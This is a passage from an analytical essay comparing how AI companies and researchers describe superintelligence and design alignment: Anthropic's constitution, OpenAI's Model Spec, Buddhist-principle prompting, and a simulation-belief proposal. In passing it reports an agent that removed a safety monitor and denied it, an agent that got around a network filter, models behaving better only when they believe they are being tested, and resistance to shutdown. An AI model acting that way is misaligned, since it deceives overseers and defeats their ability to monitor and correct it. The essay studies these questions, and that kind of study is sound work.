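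Errors can build up when alignment proceeds one generation at a time. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on its alignment intact, the chance of alignment surviving ten generations would be about 60%. Leike's approach therefore needs each generation to improve alignment methods as well as apply them.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI had described superintelligence as a possible cause of human extinction and had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but half a dozen people familiar with the work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that share. The promise did not cover computing power OpenAI bought later, so if the company's total had grown tenfold over the four years, the team's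 share would have fallen to 2%.

### Three companies that promise superintelligence

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Their founding statement says that superintelligence is within reach and that the company has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", but it doesn't define "safe". They planned to improve the AI's abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and to release nothing before then so that product schedules wouldn't put pressure on them.

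A company that releases nothing avoids commercial pressure but can't learn from customers' complaints. Sutskever seems to have come to see this as a drawback. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it was like. He also suggested building an AI that cares about all sentient life. He still expected superintelligence, so his change of plan doesn't reflect a change in that forecast.

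Mark Zuckerberg described superintelligence in much more domestic terms in "Personal Superintelligence", a letter published in July 2025. He hoped it would be a tool for personal empowerment, and wrote that Meta would give everyone an AI to direct towards whatever they valued. He contrasted this with companies that wanted to automate all valuable work centrally. He expected people to use superintelligence mainly through devices such as glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. He wrote little about alignment beyond promising to be rigorous about risks and careful about which models to publish.

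Gabriel's objection that users can want foolish or cruel things applies here too. Meta sells glasses and advertising, so the future Zuckerberg describes suits its business.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, proposed "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He wanted very capable systems that always serve people, and preferred specialised ones, for instance in medicine, to a single unlimited system with high autonomy. He expected superhuman AI but treated alignment as a matter of degree. He acknowledged that nobody had a reassuring answer to how people would control an AI that surpassed them and kept getting smarter, and he thought they would have to go on containing and aligning it forever.

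Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had kept Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own. The two companies revised the agreement in October 2025, and Suleyman announced his superintelligence team about a week later. The revision probably influenced the timing.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long account of how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is addressed mainly to Claude, and the company uses it in training. The document calls powerful AI models "a new kind of force in the world" but describes Claude in terms normally reserved for people, such as "virtue" and "wisdom". Anthropic says it uses these terms because Claude learned from human writing and will probably reason with human concepts anyway.

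OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that smarter models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

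**Accepting correction.** Both companies want a corrigible model. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI has added a section instructing GPT to actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, make its actions easy to follow, and report any sign that it or its oversight has gone wrong. GPT may say that it disagrees with a decision.

Anthropic likewise ranks human oversight above everything else it wants from Claude, including ethics, as Fortune (2026) reported when the company released Claude's constitution in January. Anthropic reasons there that training is imperfect and could leave Claude with bad values it doesn't notice, so people must be able to find and fix them. Claude doesn't have to agree with Anthropic about what is true or good. It may object, and may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it must not lie, sabotage work or resist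 retraining to get its way. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes the passage that asks Claude to be a "transparent conscientious objector", which means admitting that it isn't helping rather than secretly doing a poor job.

If a company decides to retrain its model in a way the model thinks is unwise, GPT should report its disagreement and let the retraining go ahead. Claude should do much the same, though it might decline to help with the retraining.

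OpenAI and Anthropic differ more over the model's own values. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, which models are not supposed to pursue on their own initiative. The Spec is built around a "chain of command" that ranks instructions. OpenAI writes the Spec, developers direct their applications within it, and users direct the model within those limits. Anthropic wants Claude to care about the people it affects, not merely to comply. The company worries that a model trained only to conform would have no other morals to fall back on if it stopped conforming.

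A model that values only obedience to its proper superiors may have nothing to guide it if a thief steals it and starts giving it orders, whereas one that cares about people could refuse to help the thief hurt them. But a model with strong values of its own might also decide that its rightful owners were doing harm. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution* reported that several acquaintances preferred OpenAI's approach for this reason. They thought that long-term goals made it easier for an AI to conclude that it should subvert human control for the greater good.

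Anthropic tries to guard against this by ranking oversight above Claude's other values, and accepts that Claude may therefore fail to act in some rare case where defying people would have been right. It is an open question whether this ranking, or OpenAI's chain of command, would hold in a much more capable model.

**Users' independence of judgement.** Neither company wants people to defer to its model without thinking. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". If a user seems likely to regret sending an angry email, GPT can mention this, but the user decides whether to send it. Mowshowitz likewise says that GPT should warn people when they are being foolish and then let them go ahead.

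OpenAI objects to a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants or what future society should choose. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have had an AI act on its prediction of what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

Anthropic asks Claude to avoid manipulating people and to be wary of encouraging them to depend on it, but allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, but someone who relies on Claude for all their emotional support might be better off having other sources of support too. This is a sensible test, but Claude has to guess what the person would endorse, so it makes some of the judgements that OpenAI wants to leave to the user.

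Both companies expect their models to become more capable than people in many fields, and both respond by telling the models to protect people's judgement. Critics of the godlike picture would have predicted the opposite. But neither company says its models always behave as intended. Constantin notes that a week before the new Spec came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

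### Asking religious leaders about right and wrong

Some developers have looked to religion for help with their models' morals. Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Anthropic's meetings with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, said at the Vatican's presentation of the Pope's encyclical that these "are not questions a lab can answer". Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher of religion at the University of Notre Dame who attended one of the meetings, was impressed by its rigor.

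These meetings don't treat AI as a god. If anything, the developers are admitting that they and their models don't know enough about morality, so they ask people who have thought about it for longer. They might want the same advice for a tool that millions of people consult about their marriages.

Sam Altman has suggested that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views. Averages work poorly when traditions disagree about what matters. Many Hindus avoid beef, Muslims and Jews avoid pork, and most Christians eat both, but an average of these rules would not help anyone decide what to eat. A model could describe each rule and help people follow their own, which is closer to how GPT is meant to behave under the Model Spec.

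Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objects that developers who try to extract moral principles from religion are treating it as a rule book. This approach suits religions based on scripture, especially Judaism, Christianity and Islam, better than ones in which ritual or relationships matter more. Developers could consult every tradition and still favour some by asking them all the same kind of question.

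The meetings may also help a company's reputation. Anthropic could show how much the meetings matter by publishing a list of the passages it changed because of them and the advice it turned down.

### Building in Buddhist wisdom

Two research proposals start from the premise that AI will become too capable for people to control from outside. Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, compare people trying to control a superintelligence to a chess novice trying to outmanoeuvre a grandmaster. They argue that rules can miss situations nobody foresaw, that a model may learn to hide its reasoning from people who inspect it, and that it may manipulate the feedback that trains it. They conclude that morality has to be part of how the AI understands the world.

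They take four principles from Buddhism:

- Mindfulness means that the AI keeps watch on its own processes, so that it notices when it has picked up a harmful subgoal.
- Emptiness means that it treats its goals and beliefs as approximate and dependent on context, so that it doesn't pursue any of them fanatically.
- Non-duality means that it doesn't draw a sharp line between itself and others, and so has less reason to see them as opponents.
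- Boundless care means that it wants all beings to flourish, without favourites.

Developers could write these principles into a constitution, reward a model for reasoning with them, or design a new kind of AI around them. Laukkonen and colleagues took a much simpler approach, prompting GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to reflect on the principles before it answered questions from AILuminate, a benchmark for how models handle hazardous requests. The prompts improved its performance, particularly when they combined the principles. In a later version, retitled "Contemplative Artificial Intelligence", they reported an improvement of about one standard deviation and said the prompts also made models far more cooperative in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to betray the other.

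The experiment can't support the main claim. It relied on a prompt, which is an instruction from outside, and according to the proposal such instructions will stop working. GPT-4o was also not close to superintelligent. A model that answers hazardous requests more carefully after reading about compassion may simply be good at following a hint. A more relevant experiment would train the principles into a model, then test whether it deceives people when it could gain from doing so, without a prompt reminding it to be kind.

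The principles are also in tension, because an AI that holds every goal lightly might hold its care for others lightly too. An AI could also understand that it depends on others without caring about them, just as a farmer can know that his income depends on his pigs without caring about the pigs. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis applies to a machine that sounds wise as much as to any other.

The larger difficulty is that people would have to instil the principles from outside, with today's imperfect methods, and would want to be able to correct any mistakes. The argument that outside control will fail is therefore also a reason to choose the principles very carefully. It doesn't show that developers can do without correction in the meantime.

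### Giving an AI a god of its own

In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Habdank (2026) proposes making the AI believe in a worldview he calls Simulation Theology. In this worldview, the universe is a computer simulation, and whoever runs it is using human lives as training data, much as engineers train robots in virtual worlds before building real ones.

An AI that accepted this would have a few reasons to behave well. The simulation exists for humanity and would be worthless without it, so if humanity were gone, the operator would probably shut down the simulation and the AI with it. The operator also sees everything, so the AI can't misbehave in secret. Habdank also derives a reason to respect human freedom. If an AI manipulates someone, that person's choices no longer show how they would otherwise have acted, which spoils the data.

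The idea builds on evidence that models behave better when they think someone is testing them. Habdank cites a study of 16 models in which Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. Human supervision is also slow. In one 2026 case, a monitoring system flagged within 15 minutes an agent that had got around a network filter, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A model that believed it was always under observation would not expect any chance to misbehave unobserved.

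Habdank proposes experiments but reports no results. The central one would test whether the purpose, the threat and the observer work better together than separately.

Suppose the AI would gain *G* by betraying people if the worldview were false, and lose *L* if it were true. It should behave well if its confidence in the worldview is above *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). If it would lose 99 times as much as it would gain, 1% confidence is enough. This is Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward far exceeds what they would give up. It has the same weakness as the original, since an AI might give equal weight to an operator who wants to watch a machine take over a planet, and the two threats would then cancel out. Habdank himself cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that people who might be living in a simulation should care less about others and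 try to be more entertaining.

Habdank presents the three reasons as covering one another's weaknesses, but they all depend on the AI believing that it lives in a simulation of this kind. If it stops believing this, it loses all three reasons at once. He concedes that the most misaligned systems may be the least receptive, or may only pretend to believe.

The threat also works only on an AI that wants to go on existing, and that desire makes an AI less corrigible. Habdank could answer that resisting shutdown would mean coercing people, which the worldview forbids. But a developer would be relying on the worldview to restrain a desire the developer could have tried not to give the AI.

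Some people will also object that this is lying to the AI. Habdank insists that the worldview must be public and contradict nothing known about reality, which rules out plain falsehood. But encouraging a belief because it is useful, without evidence for it, is still hard to reconcile with wanting an AI that reasons honestly. A superintelligence would probably ask why it held the belief.

### Whether the description explains the design

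The table sets out what each developer or researcher had in mind.

| Plan | Description of AI | What alignment must achieve | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment team (2023) | Immensely powerful and possibly fatal to humanity | It follows human intent | An AI researcher that helps align its successors |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | A superintelligence within reach | Safety stays ahead of ability | No products before the superintelligence |
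| Meta (2025) | A tool for personal empowerment | It serves each user's aims | Assistants in glasses and other devices |
| Microsoft (2025) | A very capable servant of humanity | It stays within limits, permanently | Specialised systems with restricted autonomy |
| Anthropic's constitution (2026) | A new kind of force with a human-like character | It accepts oversight and has good values | Training in character, with oversight ranked first |
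| OpenAI's Model Spec (2026) | A capable model that people direct | It is faithful to human intent | Ranked instructions, with values to fill the gaps |
| Laukkonen and colleagues | Too capable for outside constraints | It cares about all beings | Buddhist principles built into its reasoning |
| Habdank | Too fast and complex to supervise | It protects humanity unobserved | Belief in an all-seeing operator |

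People who share a description of AI can still build or propose different things. Sutskever and Leike endorsed the same description of superintelligence in 2023. Within a year, Sutskever had founded a company that planned to release nothing until it had a safe superintelligence, and Leike had joined Anthropic, which sells access to each new model. Yoshua Bengio also fears superhuman agents, but his proposed Scientist AI would have no goals.

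Firms that describe AI differently can also end up with similar designs, or even the same model. Microsoft's Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so people have used largely the same software under two companies' descriptions of what AI is. OpenAI describes its models mainly through rules and Anthropic through character, yet both companies train their models on written principles and want them to accept being shut down.

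OpenAI's October revision comes close to a natural experiment, because the company changed what it called the model and reorganised the whole text around values. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The absolute prohibitions and the basic ranking of instructions had not changed. OpenAI did drop sections that asked the model to love humanity and be curious, which Mowshowitz regretted. It also let users override a previously fixed rule about controlling side effects, though this may make little practical difference. The company had already kept its central aim of following human intent when it moved from warning of extinction in 2023 to writing a practical rulebook in 2026.

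Forecasts of AI's abilities don't explain the designs very well either, since all these developers expect AI to surpass people in important ways but disagree about what to build. Much of the disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic is about training. They have to guess whether a model trained mainly to follow instructions would behave worse in an unforeseen situation than one trained to have values of its own. A developer could change its mind about this without changing its forecast or the metaphor it uses for AI.

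A company's view of what AI is seems to matter in at least one case. Anthropic takes seriously the possibility that Claude is conscious, and in 2025 it gave some models the ability to end abusive conversations. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that since November 2026 the company's usage policy has also banned sustained and needless cruelty to the models, while still allowing ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Suleyman rejects the idea of conscious AI. He and Anthropic could agree about everything AI can do and still differ on these protections, because they disagree about whether a model can be mistreated. That is more than a disagreement about words, since it concerns a fact, or at least how to act when nobody knows the fact.

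Descriptions of AI may also change AI itself, as descriptions of crime or the economy can't, because developers train models on them. Anthropic says that its constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, and that encouraging some human-like qualities may be desirable. A model trained on many statements that it is wise might act with more confidence in its own judgement, whatever its developers believe. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on texts that contain the same rules but describe one copy as a tool and the other as a wise adviser. They could then compare how readily each copy accepted shutdown and how hard it pressed users to take its advice.

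### Commercial and legal motives

Companies also have ordinary business reasons for their designs. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company's "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm as one of its aims. A model that refuses to help with a crime serves that aim whether or not anyone thinks of it as godlike. So does a model that follows instructions reliably, since developers who pay to build products on it need to know what it will do.

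Anthropic has commercial reasons to emphasise oversight. Fortune reports that it has worked hard to present Claude as the safer choice for businesses, many of which want to automate work without risking their operations. A bank that wants software it can stop and correct wants a mild form of corrigibility, but it has less reason to pay for protection against an AI takeover.

Commercial pressure can also work against a stated goal such as encouraging people to think for themselves, because a company earns more if they consult its model about everything. OpenAI says in its account of the Spec that it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Outsiders could check this by looking at what the company does when a change to the model makes people more independent but also makes them use it less.

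Anthropic's constitution applies to the main Claude models that anyone can use, and the company says that some models built for specialised purposes don't fully fit it. Anthropic presumably holds the same view of what AI is when it builds those models, so the differences must come largely from what the models are for and who wants them.
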